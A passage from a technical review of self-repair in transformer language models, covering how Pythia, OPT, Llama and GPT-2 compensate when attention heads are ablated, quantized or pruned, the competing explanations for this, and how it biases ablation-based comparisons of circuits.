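The harm $H$ equals $D - R - B - N$ by construction. With the divisor from the intact run, the ablated heads change the logit difference by $-D$, the suppression heads by $+R$ and everything else by $+B$. $N$ is the rest of the change, and $H$ is the total change with its sign reversed. Total repair is $D - H$, which equals $R + B + N$. $R$, $B$ or $N$ can be negative, in which case it adds to the harm.

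Besides backup heads, the "backup response" $B$ includes MLP layers and the retrieval heads that the researchers left intact. It also counts reduced suppression, as when an MLP neuron stops cancelling the right name or a suppression head missing from the list subtracts less. Increases and decreases within $B$ cancel each other out.

For the ablation of ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the repair terms add up to

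$$R + B + N = 0.32 + 0.51 + 0.14 = 0.97$$

The logit difference therefore fell by 0.97 less than the ten heads had contributed. For example, if they had contributed 2 logits, it would have fallen by 1.03.

Gupta and colleagues use the term "standing suppression" for the amount that the suppression heads subtract in the intact model. In GPT-2 XL, it was 0.41 logits, or about 9% of the logit difference. With ten heads ablated, only 0.09 logits were left to release, unless the suppression heads began to raise the right name's logit. This helps explain why release supplied a smaller share of the repair in larger ablations. In their largest ablations, the removed contributions exceeded the whole logit difference, yet the model still favoured the right name on average.

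### Why the models need equal damage

Gupta and colleagues first ablated the same number of heads in every model. The top ten heads contributed between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the model. Repair fell from about 80% of the deficit in the 410M model to about 29% in the 12B model. But a model may repair a small loss more fully than a large loss, because its suppressors can release only a limited amount. The comparison therefore confounds model size with the amount of damage.

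To separate them, the researchers compared the models at a deficit of 0.5 logits, however many heads that took. No whole number of heads gave exactly that deficit, so they interpolated. For example, if ablating three heads gave a deficit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, and ablating four gave a deficit of 0.6 and a harm of 0.3, they would estimate a harm of 0.2 at a deficit of 0.5.

At a deficit of about 0.5 logits, the 410M model repaired about 0.55 and ended 0.05 above its intact score. The 12B model repaired about 0.12 and ended 0.38 below. Their intact logit differences are 4.31 and 4.32, so the deficit is about the same share of the score in both. The 12B model lost less than a tenth of its score, so it could still do the task.

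Gupta and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They used 1,000 sentences to choose which heads to ablate and how strongly, and measured the effects on 2,000 new ones. Where removing whole heads didn't give the intended deficit, they weakened the last head instead of zeroing it. The last column shows the share repaired, calculated from their figures.

| Pythia model | $D$ | Release | Other heads | MLP layers | $N$ | $H$ | Share repaired |
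|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

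The decline seems abrupt rather than gradual. Repair is complete up to 1.4 billion parameters, falls by more than half at 2.8 billion, and stays at that level at 6.9 and 12 billion. The largest Pythia model in Rushing and Nanda's main comparison had 1 billion parameters, so they would have missed a similar drop on ordinary text.

### How much suppression there is to release

The 410M model has about 1.1 logits of standing suppression, or 25% of its logit difference, while the 12B model has 0.2 logits, or 5%. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, releasing suppression repaired about 73% of the loss in the 410M model (roughly 0.37 logits) and slightly more than 10% in the 12B model (roughly 0.05 logits). Even if the 12B model had released all of its suppression, it would have covered less than half of the deficit.

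Standing suppression explains the contrast between these two models well, but it doesn't explain the step. In the 1B and 1.4B models, release was about zero in the stricter test, lower than in any of the larger models. Other heads accounted for the full recovery in both.

Part of the reason may be that, for the size comparisons, the researchers counted each model's two highest-scoring heads as suppression heads even when neither passed the weight tests. Some of these heads may not suppress the right name. The freezing test suggests a different explanation for the 1B model.

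### Protective responses in the larger models

Gupta and colleagues measure the contribution of other heads as a share of the loss that remains after release, $D - R$. Other heads restored about 80% of this remainder in the 410M model and about 9% in the 12B model. The gap is so wide partly because the remainder was only 0.21 logits in the 410M model, compared with 0.78 in the 12B model. The other heads contributed 0.17 logits in the 410M model and 0.07 in the 12B model. Their contribution was 1.11 logits in the 1B model and 0.75 in the 1.4B model, so the fall to the 12B model is larger from these two sizes than from 410M.

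A small net contribution could mean that few heads respond, or that many respond in opposite directions. To find out which, the researchers selected the smallest set of heads that supplied 90% of the positive response and repeated the ablation with these heads frozen at the last word. In another run, they also froze the suppression heads.

| Pythia model | Backup heads frozen | Harm, nothing frozen | Harm, backups frozen | Harm, backups and suppressors frozen |
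|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 1 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 14 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Freezing the backups increased the harm in every model. In the 12B model it added 0.30 logits, about twice as much as in the 410M model, although the net contribution of other heads there was only 0.07. Large models therefore still have heads whose response protects the answer. The added harm shows no trend with size: it was largest at 2.8B, at 0.84 logits, and second smallest at 6.9B, at 0.11. (At 1.4B, freezing also reduced the deficit by 0.05 logits, because the researchers had only weakened the last ablated head, and it could still react to the others.)

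With both groups frozen, the three largest models lost more than the ablated heads had contributed, and the 2.8B model lost twice as much. The components that could still respond must therefore have increased the damage overall, which is the downstream breakage that Rushing and Nanda describe. The 1B model also lost slightly more than its deficit.

The 1B results show that the two kinds of repair can depend closely on each other. A single head supplied nearly all of the positive response, yet freezing it added only 0.10 logits of harm. Freezing the suppressors too added another 0.94, even though they had released nothing in the ordinary ablation. The backup head probably restores support for the right name, so the suppressors keep subtracting from it. When the head is frozen, that support stays weak and the suppressors release instead. If so, the release column in the earlier table greatly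 understates how much the 1B model's suppressors can release.

Gupta and colleagues point out that one head responds in the 1B model and 34 respond in the 12B model. They suggest that a response spread over more heads may include more changes that cancel each other, but they don't test this. The 1B model is an unusual starting point, however, because it has only 128 heads, a third as many as the 410M model. The share of heads that respond hardly changes between some other sizes, such as 410M (9 of 384 heads) and 2.8B (19 of 1,024), where it is about 2%.

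Tigges and colleagues saw a similar spread in intact Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The number of components in the name circuit rose with model size (correlation 0.72). They conclude that more heads share the same roles in larger models, but individual heads don't necessarily become more specialized.

### The overshoot hypothesis

Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens to measure the logit difference after every layer of the intact models. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead rose above its final value partway through and then fell, which they call an overshoot. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the lead was largest at the last layer. This difference may explain why smaller models have more standing suppression.

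One hypothesis is that smaller models copy the right name too strongly and rely on later suppression to correct the excess, while larger models build the answer more accurately. Larger models would then need less correction and have less suppression to release after an ablation.

The study tested whether overshoot and standing suppression develop together, using ten training checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, for each of the 410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models. At each checkpoint, it measured the overshoot and identified the suppression heads again. Standing suppression broadly followed the overshoot. In some periods both rose, in others both levelled off or declined after an earlier rise, and in some cases both stayed weak. This pattern is compatible with suppression developing to correct the overshoot, but the study only observed the checkpoints, so something else could drive both.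 It excluded the 2.8B and 12B models because the origin of their intermediate checkpoints could not be confirmed.

The overshoot also depends on the measure. When the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name, the average score peaked at the last layer in all six models. The overshoot is therefore a lead over "John" that later shrinks, rather than generally excessive confidence in "Mary". A head that suppresses "Mary" should reduce both measures, although other late components could hide its effect on the comparison with all other tokens. Part of the fall in the lead over "John" comes from rescaling the residual stream at each layer, so suppression cannot explain all of it.

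Some evidence from interventions suggests that suppression corrects copying. When Dahiya and Blondin inserted a suppression head's final weights into early checkpoints, the logit difference rose from −0.70 to +1.88 in the 410M model and from −0.54 to +0.98 in the 1B model, much as it had in the 160M model. This closed 68% and 41% of the gap to the fully trained models. But these heads lower "John", while the standing suppression in Gupta and colleagues' account lowers "Mary", so the experiment supports the general idea of a late correction but not the specific claim about overshoot.

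Correction in general doesn't seem to disappear in larger models either. Patrawala and colleagues found cancellation between neighbouring layers across model sizes. In OLMo 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the cancellation was absent 5% of the way through training, appeared by 21%, and became stronger after that. These results don't contradict the hypothesis, because the study didn't include Pythia and the cancellation need not involve the answer's logit. But they do suggest that any decline in correction is specific to tasks like this one.

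### OPT and Llama

OPT provides a partial check on the Pythia trend. Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison of release at a deficit of 0.5 logits on OPT models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The share of the loss that remained after release grew with model size. At 6.7 billion parameters, the remaining loss slightly exceeded the deficit, so the suppressors subtracted a little more after the ablation than before.

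This comparison covers only release. In separate ablations of increasing size, both the smallest and the largest OPT models showed substantial repair, so other components must account for much of it in the largest. Because these ablations didn't match the damage across models, they can't show whether total repair declines with size in OPT as it does in Pythia.

Gupta and colleagues studied only one Llama model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so they could not compare sizes within that family. Ablating its retrieval heads lowered the logit difference by less than the heads had contributed to it, and release, the backup response and normalization again accounted for the gap. This is direct evidence of repair on the name task in a Llama model, although McDougall and colleagues had found no clear counterparts of the GPT-2 heads in Llama 2.

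### Quantization and pruning

Gupta and colleagues are mainly interested in compression methods such as quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, and pruning, which removes parts of the model. Both methods damage attention heads less selectively than ablation does, and self-repair could hide some of that damage.

The researchers rounded the weights of the retrieval heads to 4-bit integers, using a grid of 15 possible values per weight. The heads still work after rounding, so the deficit is the measured drop in their direct contribution. In one experiment on the 410M model, they chose a poor grid to cause more damage. Ten heads lost 1.70 logits of contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, so the model repaired about two-thirds of the loss.

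When model sizes were compared using a better grid, at deficits as close to 0.5 logits as possible, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia 410M to 91% in Pythia 12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, it rose from 41% at 125M to 98% at 6.7B.

Recovery after quantization follows the same trend as recovery after ablation, but at a similar deficit the 410M model recovered only 45% after quantization, compared with complete recovery after zero ablation. The percentage recovered after zero ablation is therefore a poor predictor of how well the same model will tolerate compression.

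Gupta and colleagues conclude that compression that is nearly harmless in a small model can be damaging in a large one. Earlier results seem to conflict with this. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) found that, when quantized, larger models lost less accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that, among models trained on the same amount of data, quantization increased the loss of larger ones less. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of data.

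These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. The earlier studies measured overall performance, which depends on both how much damage quantization does and how much of it the model repairs. Suppose quantization removes 1 logit of contribution from a small model, which repairs 60% of the loss, and 0.3 logits from a large model, which repairs 10%. The large model repairs a much smaller share but is left with a smaller loss, 0.27 logits compared with 0.40. Quantization did little direct damage to some of the models Gupta and colleagues tested. The deficit stayed below 0.5 logits after they quantized 40 heads in Pythia 1.4B and 170 in Pythia 2.8B.

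Model size may not be the main influence on quantization damage. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) studied training runs of models with up to 32 billion parameters and attributed the damage to how the learning rate interacts with other training settings.

The pruning results are less consistent. Gupta and colleagues disabled half of all attention heads at once, sparing the suppression heads. In deliberately "unlucky" selections, which included as many of the top ten retrieval heads as possible, repair stayed positive but declined with model size. In ordinary random selections, it varied around zero with no steady trend. Pruning this many heads also removes heads that would have responded, so it is a weak test of how well an otherwise intact model compensates.

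### One task and one training run per size

All of these size comparisons use the name task, with sentences built from 30 templates. A larger model might repair retrieval less fully but another function more fully.

There is also only one trained model at each size. Gupta and colleagues' confidence intervals describe variation between sentences, so they can't show how much another training run of the same size would differ. This matters because the result depends on a change between two neighbouring sizes, and the 1B and 1.4B models recover differently from the 410M model. Biderman and colleagues trained one copy of each model because of the cost, estimating that 25 runs of each would require about $10 million of computing.

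*PolyPythias* (2025) has since brought the number of runs to ten at each of five model sizes, but the largest is 410M. Researchers could use them to measure how much repair varies between runs of the 410M model, but not to test whether the step is real. Dahiya and Blondin found the early preference for the wrong name in all nine of the new 160M runs they checked, so at least that feature of the name task doesn't depend on a particular run.

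Zero ablation is another weakness, because some of the measured release or backup response may be a reaction to losing the constant part of the heads' output. If heads in small models have a larger constant output than those in large models, zero ablation would disturb the small models more and could create part of the trend. Repeating the comparison with mean or resample ablation would test this.

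## Recruited substitutes or standing opposition: why repair happens

Many language models partly compensate for the loss of an attention head, although developers don't train them to do so. Researchers have suggested several causes: dropout during training, side effects of the ablation itself, layers that keep correcting a provisional answer, and opposition between components that exists before any ablation. These explanations differ mainly in what they imply about the compensating components in the intact model. The components may be substitutes that do little until the ablation recruits them, or standing opponents that already cancel part of the ablated component's output and cancel less once that output is gone.

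### Dropout

Dropout might favour backups by training a model to work with some of its features missing. It can't be necessary, though, because Chinchilla and Pythia show self-repair without it. The Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was also trained without stochastic depth or layer dropout, which skip whole layers at random during training and so resemble ablating a layer much more closely than ordinary dropout does.

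Ordinary dropout is also a poor match for ablation. At GPT-2's rate, it removes about a tenth of the entries in a layer's output, scattered across the layer, so a model almost never loses a whole head. Even GPT-2 could therefore learn to tolerate scattered gaps without learning to replace a missing head.

Training on damage might still make repair stronger. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLP layers on error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models could often continue a sequence correctly even with some of its numbers corrupted. At first, accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the positions were corrupt. After fine-tuning on moderately corrupted sequences, it fell to 50% only when 90% were corrupt, with no measurable loss of accuracy on clean sequences.

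Garg and Beck call this "related but distinct" from repair after ablation. A sequence that rises by two at each step is redundant, so a model can work out the next number from the intact ones without any component compensating for another. They also disabled half or more of the heads in one layer at a time, up to all eight, and accuracy averaged over the layers hardly fell. But they didn't compare the heads' direct effects with the change in the logit, so this could be redundancy without self-repair. The study shows that a model can recover from damage that wasn't in its training, and that training on damage can help a great deal, but only for damaged inputs.

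### Activations that no text produces

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed the repair they saw was intentional. They became more doubtful after finding that normalization contributes to it whether or not anything needs repairing. Training also doesn't reward a model for responding sensibly to the mismatched activations that an ablation creates. They suggest that many cases of self-repair could be uninteresting side effects of this kind.

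This explanation does not easily account for the direction of the effect. Arbitrary responses to meaningless activations should lower the correct token's logit about as often as they raise it, but for many late heads in several model families, the responses raise it on average. Normalization does push in a consistent direction, because it enlarges whatever logit is already there, but it accounts for only part of the repair.

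If repair required unnatural activations, it should disappear when the replacement is close to what the component normally produces. Ahmad and colleagues gave single neurons values between those they take on two real statements, and later units responded throughout that range. This evidence is incomplete because the rest of the model was still processing the original statement. Copy suppression is better evidence because copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a predicted word in intact models on ordinary text. Unnatural activations may explain some of the size and variability of self-repair, but they don't explain why the opposing heads exist.

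### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda tentatively propose a hypothesis they call iterative inference, which builds on earlier work on residual networks. Models usually build up the right token's logit over many layers, so they can be fairly accurate even without the last layer. According to the hypothesis, many components read the residual stream as a current guess about the next token and add something that reduces its error.

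On this account, an early component in the name task writes a signal that a name needs copying, and several later heads can copy it. The earliest of these heads copies the name and probably also writes a signal that the task is complete, which keeps the others inactive. Ablating that head leaves the first signal in the residual stream without the completion signal, so the next capable head copies the name. Repair would then follow from how heads normally divide the work, even if the model never had heads ablated during training.

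To look for completion signals, Rushing and Nanda took a head's output from one run, then ran the model again with that output added to the residual stream that the same head reads. A head that responds to its own completion signal should contribute less in the second run. When they added the output of head L21H1 in GPT-2 medium at one, three and five times its normal strength, the head's direct effect fell in proportion.

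They call such heads self-repressing. They also found self-reinforcing heads, which contributed more, and heads that did some of both, but they don't report how common each type is. A signal that a task is complete might be expected to act more like a switch, so the proportional fall is also a little surprising. Normalization may be a simpler explanation. Adding a large vector lengthens the residual stream, so the normalization before the head shrinks everything else the head reads. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated vector of the same length would show how much of the fall comes from normalization.

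The hypothesis also fits the backup name movers, which began to copy names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the name movers' input. That input should contain the request but not the completion signal, though it also lacks much else.

Rushing and Nanda list evidence against their own hypothesis, including their anecdote about previous-token and induction heads. Some circuits also depend on steps that later layers could not easily repeat, such as the work of the S-inhibition heads in the name task. They suggest that some tasks may be too basic or too complex for several heads to share. This is reasonable, but a hypothesis with exceptions for the simplest and hardest tasks is difficult to refute unless someone specifies beforehand which tasks it covers.

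A more specific test would examine what a compensating layer supplies. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the attention layer that compensated in Chinchilla replaced only the lost logit or also the information that the ablated layer would have passed on to later layers. If the compensating layer performs the unfinished task, it should replace both. McGrath and colleagues suggest ablating several layers in combination to find out.

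### Neighbouring layers that cancel each other

Correction between layers occurs even without ablation. Patrawala and colleagues found that the outputs of neighbouring layers partly cancel on ordinary text in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. Their average cosine similarity was −0.2, which means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first wrote if the two outputs have equal norms. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly at right angles to each other or in similar directions.

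Vectors with thousands of dimensions rarely have a similarity as low as −0.2 by chance. For random vectors of 4,096 entries, the length used in Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of the similarity is $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, so even −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero. Patrawala and colleagues also paired real outputs from the two layers, drawing each independently, and a typical case of cancellation was still about three standard deviations from the mean of these pairs.

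The amount of cancellation depends on the token. Patrawala and colleagues counted the neighbouring pairs in Llama 3.1 8B with a similarity below −0.1, and found an average of 12.4 for a line break and 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation also had high counts, while the beginning-of-text marker had none. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that cancellation helps to process tokens whose meaning depends on context, with one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones.

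This resembles iterative inference, but a layer that removes part of the previous layer's output isn't necessarily reducing the prediction error. Its behavior is closer to standing opposition. In the example above, if ablating a layer also removes the next layer's cancellation, the residual stream would lose only a net four-fifths of the ablated layer's output.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models show no such pattern, so it can't explain the name movers and their backups, which are the best-studied case.

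Patrawala and colleagues point out that Phi-3, though based on Llama 2, has dropout after its attention and MLP parts, as GPT-2 does. If dropout explains the difference, its effect here is the opposite of what we would expect from the dropout hypothesis. A layer can't reliably cancel the previous layer's output when dropout randomly removes features from it, so dropout may prevent one form of compensation. This is still a guess, because only two families lack the pattern.

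### Putting every ablation on one scale

Ahmad and colleagues argue that standing opposition is the general explanation of self-repair. Their main evidence comes from the true-or-false experiments, in which each statement has a partner with the opposite truth value. They use the term "core" for the one or two MLP neurons that strongly influence a model's answer.

An ordinary ablation compares two states, with the component and without it. Two measurements can't distinguish a gradual response from a sudden one, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the core's signal in steps. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and their difference is $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then gives a dose of

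$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is +1 if the neuron keeps its own activation and −1 if it takes its partner's. At 0, the neuron has the same value on both statements, so it no longer helps tell true statements from false ones. Here are some invented activations.

| Activation on this statement | Activation on its partner | Replacement | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
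| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −7 |

The last three rows are all zero ablations. In the first, $m$ is 2 and $\Delta$ is −4, so the dose is 2(2 − 0)/(−4) = −1. Zero ablation fully reverses the neuron's signal here rather than deleting it, because the neuron's activation on the opposite statement is zero. The same ablation changes nothing on the opposite statement. If the two activations are close together, as in the last row, zero ablation goes far beyond a reversal.

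Mean ablation has the same problem on individual pairs, although its doses average about zero if true and false statements are equally common. In the true-or-false experiments, it produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. On the name task in GPT-2 small, mean-ablating head 9.6 gave a dose below −1 or above +1 on 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Some of the scatter in self-repair may therefore come from researchers unknowingly giving each text a different dose.

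### A straight line for each compensating unit

Ahmad and colleagues next measured how much each later unit contributes at each dose. They replaced the unit's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where they had shifted the core by the same amount in the opposite direction. The resulting fall in the right answer's lead is the unit's contribution $E$. If $E$ is negative, the unit was working against the right answer. Later components are free to respond, so $E$ includes indirect effects. Ahmad and colleagues propose that it follows a straight line:

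$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The first term, "own", is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal. The slope $\gamma$ describes how that contribution changes with the core's signal. A unit with a negative slope is called a counterweight, because it contributes more to the right answer as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is called a relay, and it contributes less as the signal weakens.

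One of the strongest counterweights is a neuron in Gemma 2 that raises the logits of words like "wrong". On true statements, it contributed −1.42 in the intact model and +0.47 at a dose of −1.

Choosing the units by their weights avoids a weakness of earlier studies, which ablated something and then selected the components that changed. The table shows how many units had a slope reliably different from zero. The last two columns give the share of variance the lines explained at doses left out of the fit, and the rank correlation between slope size and a prediction from the weights.

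| Model | Units tested | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Variance explained | Correlation with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 91% | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 80% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 90% | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 65% | 0.73 |
| Total | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | | |

The 68 units with reliable slopes respond to the core, but a curved response would also give a reliable slope. Testing new doses is a better way to check whether the response is straight. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +½ and −½. At these new doses, the lines differed from the measured responses by a median of 9% of each unit's range.

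Since the new doses lie between the old ones, almost any smooth curve would have fit them well. Joining the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth, so the responses bend slightly. Below −1 they flatten out, and only ten of the 68 units still follow their lines. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows a smooth response but doesn't prove that a straight line describes it best.

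The prediction from weights measures how closely the direction the core writes in matches the directions the later unit reads, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. This match predicts the rank of the slope's size but not its sign, so it doesn't show which units will compensate and which will add to the damage. It also tracks a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope. A good match doesn't rule out recruitment, because a backup that switched on only after an ablation would also have to read the core's output.

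Some of the compensation is also very small. At a dose of −1 on true statements, disabling the response of Gemma's strongest counterweight neuron removed 31% of the right answer's remaining lead, but disabling that of the corresponding neuron in Llama 3 removed only 1.7%. The same neurons respond in the base models, before instruction tuning, so the effect comes from pretraining.

Ahmad and colleagues also cite a possible sign that opposition is widespread. Mark Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that, across 18 models, the "logit mass" opposing the predicted token was a median of seven times the mass supporting it. This ratio can't come from adding up direct effects, because if the logits average zero, the top token's logit is positive and its supporters must outweigh its opponents. Even if the ratio was measured another way, it doesn't show that opposing components oppose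 less when a particular head is ablated, which they must do to cause self-repair.

### The name movers on the same scale

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small's name task, which other researchers had already mapped. The core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the paired sentences swapped the two names. Of the ten heads they tested in the two layers after the core, seven had a reliable slope and a nearly linear response, and all seven slopes were negative.

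| Head | Role | Slope | Among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

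(Head 11.6 is one of the two backups that Gong and colleagues added.)

The copy suppression head, 10.7, responded seven times as strongly as any other. Its partner, 11.10, had a curved response because it reacts to 10.7 as well as to the name movers. When Ahmad and colleagues changed the outputs of 10.7 and the name movers together, the response of 11.10 became almost linear and its slope nearly quadrupled. They describe the slope as a fixed coefficient, but here it depended on which other heads could respond.

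The count of seven also depends on the analysis. With the method used for the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes. With the intact run left out of the fit, two of the heads lost their reliable slopes and head 8.10 gained one, although it comes before the name movers and can't read their output. The large response of head 10.7 is much more convincing than the exact number of heads that follow the law.

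### A straight line can describe recruitment

Ahmad and colleagues' slopes don't establish their conclusion that deletion releases existing opposition rather than recruiting anything. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model, the later component's response is $f = -x$ under release and can be written as $f = 2 - x$ under recruitment. Both lines have a slope of −1 and differ only in the constant.

The constant in Ahmad and colleagues' law is called "own". A counterweight with a negative "own" still opposes the right answer when the core's signal is removed, but less than before. The strongest counterweight in each of the four models behaves this way. Some counterweights support the right answer once the core's signal is reversed, but this need not mean that they have taken over the core's function. The reversed core favours the wrong answer, so a unit that cancels part of its output automatically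 favours the right one. Release therefore describes these neurons better than recruitment does.

But in the published fits, "own" is positive for 19 of the 52 counterweights, though most of these are weak. One of the larger ones, an attention component in Mistral, contributes 0.22 in the intact model by its fitted line and 0.30 when the core carries no signal. It already supported the right answer and supports it more after the ablation, so by the definition used here the ablation recruits it. Name mover 10.0 in GPT-2 small also raises the right name's logit in the intact model, so calling it a counterweight means only that it contributes more when the other name movers' signal weakens.

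The two descriptions are compatible for such heads. The name movers' output turns backup heads away from the copied name, so the backups are under a standing influence in the intact model, as Ahmad and colleagues claim. Removing that influence recruits the backups by making them contribute more.

The swaps may also miss part of what the backups respond to. Exchanging "Mary" and "John" changes which name the name movers copy, but the model has to copy a name in both sentences. If the name movers write a signal that the task is complete, that signal would probably be the same in both sentences, so no dose on this scale would remove it, though ordinary ablation could. This might be why heads 10.1 and 10.6 count as backups after ablation but hardly react to the swap, although the ablation also removed a third name mover. The result on the name task is not strong evidence against iterative inference.

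### How to tell a threshold from a line

It is still unclear whether any component stays unaffected until the loss is large enough and then switches on. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule this out for components that barely respond to the core in the intact model.

Their averages could even hide an abrupt switch in the units that do respond. Suppose a unit contributes −1 on each statement until the dose falls below some threshold, and +1 from then on. If the thresholds are spread evenly between doses of +1 and −1, a quarter of the statements will have switched at +½, half at 0 and three-quarters at −½. The average contributions at the five doses are then −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which form a straight line even though the unit doesn't respond gradually on any statement. Gong and colleagues found that halving the name movers' output produced about half of the backups'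 response, which could also result from abrupt switches if it is an average over prompts.

Researchers could distinguish a proportional response from a threshold by applying many closely spaced doses to one prompt at a time and plotting each prompt's curve before averaging. Even a single prompt would give a precise curve, because the model always gives the same output for the same input. A proportional response would begin with the first small reduction in dose, while a threshold would produce a curve that stays flat and then bends or jumps. Besides swapping names, the experiment should gradually reduce a head's whole output to its average, to remove any signal that the paired sentences share.

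It should include components that contribute almost nothing in the intact model, because a hidden substitute would be among them. The true-or-false experiments contain two candidates, the Llama 3 units without a reliable slope between +1 and −1. Both began to support the right answer at a dose of −5. But their contributions there were about 0.01 logits at most, and that dose is far outside the neuron's natural range on those statements, so they are weak evidence for a threshold.

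## How self-repair distorts ablation-based replication

To test whether a mechanism found in one model exists in another, researchers often look for heads that behave alike in both models, ablate them and compare the damage. They assume that ablating heads with the same function causes the same damage. Self-repair undermines this assumption because it reduces the damage by different amounts in different models, whether other components take over the function of the ablated heads or merely stop counteracting them.

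### The bias formula

Let $r$ be the fraction of a head's lost direct effect that the rest of the model repairs. If the replacement output has no direct effect of its own, ablating the head lowers the answer's logit by

$$\text{observed effect} = \text{direct effect} \times (1 - r)$$

The effect observed when a head is ablated is its direct effect minus whatever the rest of the model repairs. Suppose the corresponding heads in two models both have a direct effect of 1.0, and the first model repairs 80% of the loss while the second repairs 10%. The observed effects are then 0.2 and 0.9, so the second head looks four and a half times as important even though the direct effects are equal. Gupta and colleagues found such a gap within the Pythia family, where removing 0.5 logits of direct contribution left Pythia 410M about 0.05 logits above its intact score and Pythia 12B about 0.38 below.

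Errors in $r$ matter most where repair is strong. If $r$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the observed effect falls by about a ninth, from 0.9 to 0.8, but if $r$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the effect halves, from 0.2 to 0.1. An estimate of $r$ that is accurate enough for a model with little repair may therefore be useless for a model with a lot.

Overcorrection makes the fraction larger than 1, and downstream breakage makes it negative. The table applies the formula to five invented cases, each of which could lead to a different error.

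| Case | Direct effect | $r$ | Observed effect | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A main head with strong repair | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Calling the mechanism absent |
| Matching heads in two models | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.9 | Inferring that the algorithms differ |
| A backup head in the intact model | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | Leaving the backup out of the circuit |
| One head under two kinds of ablation | 1.0 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.4 | Trusting a ranking that depends on the method |
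| A head whose loss disrupts later heads | 0.2 | −4 | 1.0 | Reading breakage as importance |

GPT-2 small could easily have produced the first error, since the logit difference hardly fell when Wang and colleagues ablated its three name movers.

In the second case, the two models do differ, but in the components that respond to the ablation rather than in what the ablated heads do. That difference may be worth reporting.

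### Removing a head and restoring it

Patching the same heads in opposite directions can produce very different rankings of them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of activation patching, which inserts activations from one run into another. Both use a clean sentence and a corrupted version of it. Noising runs the model on the clean sentence but replaces one head's output with its output from the corrupted sentence, so it is a form of resample ablation. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted sentence and restores one head's clean output.

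Let $Y(h, s)$ be the logit difference when the head's output comes from sentence $h$ and the rest of the model processes sentence $s$, with $c$ for clean and $x$ for corrupted. The two effects are

$$\text{noising} = Y(c,c) - Y(x,c), \qquad \text{denoising} = Y(c,x) - Y(x,x)$$

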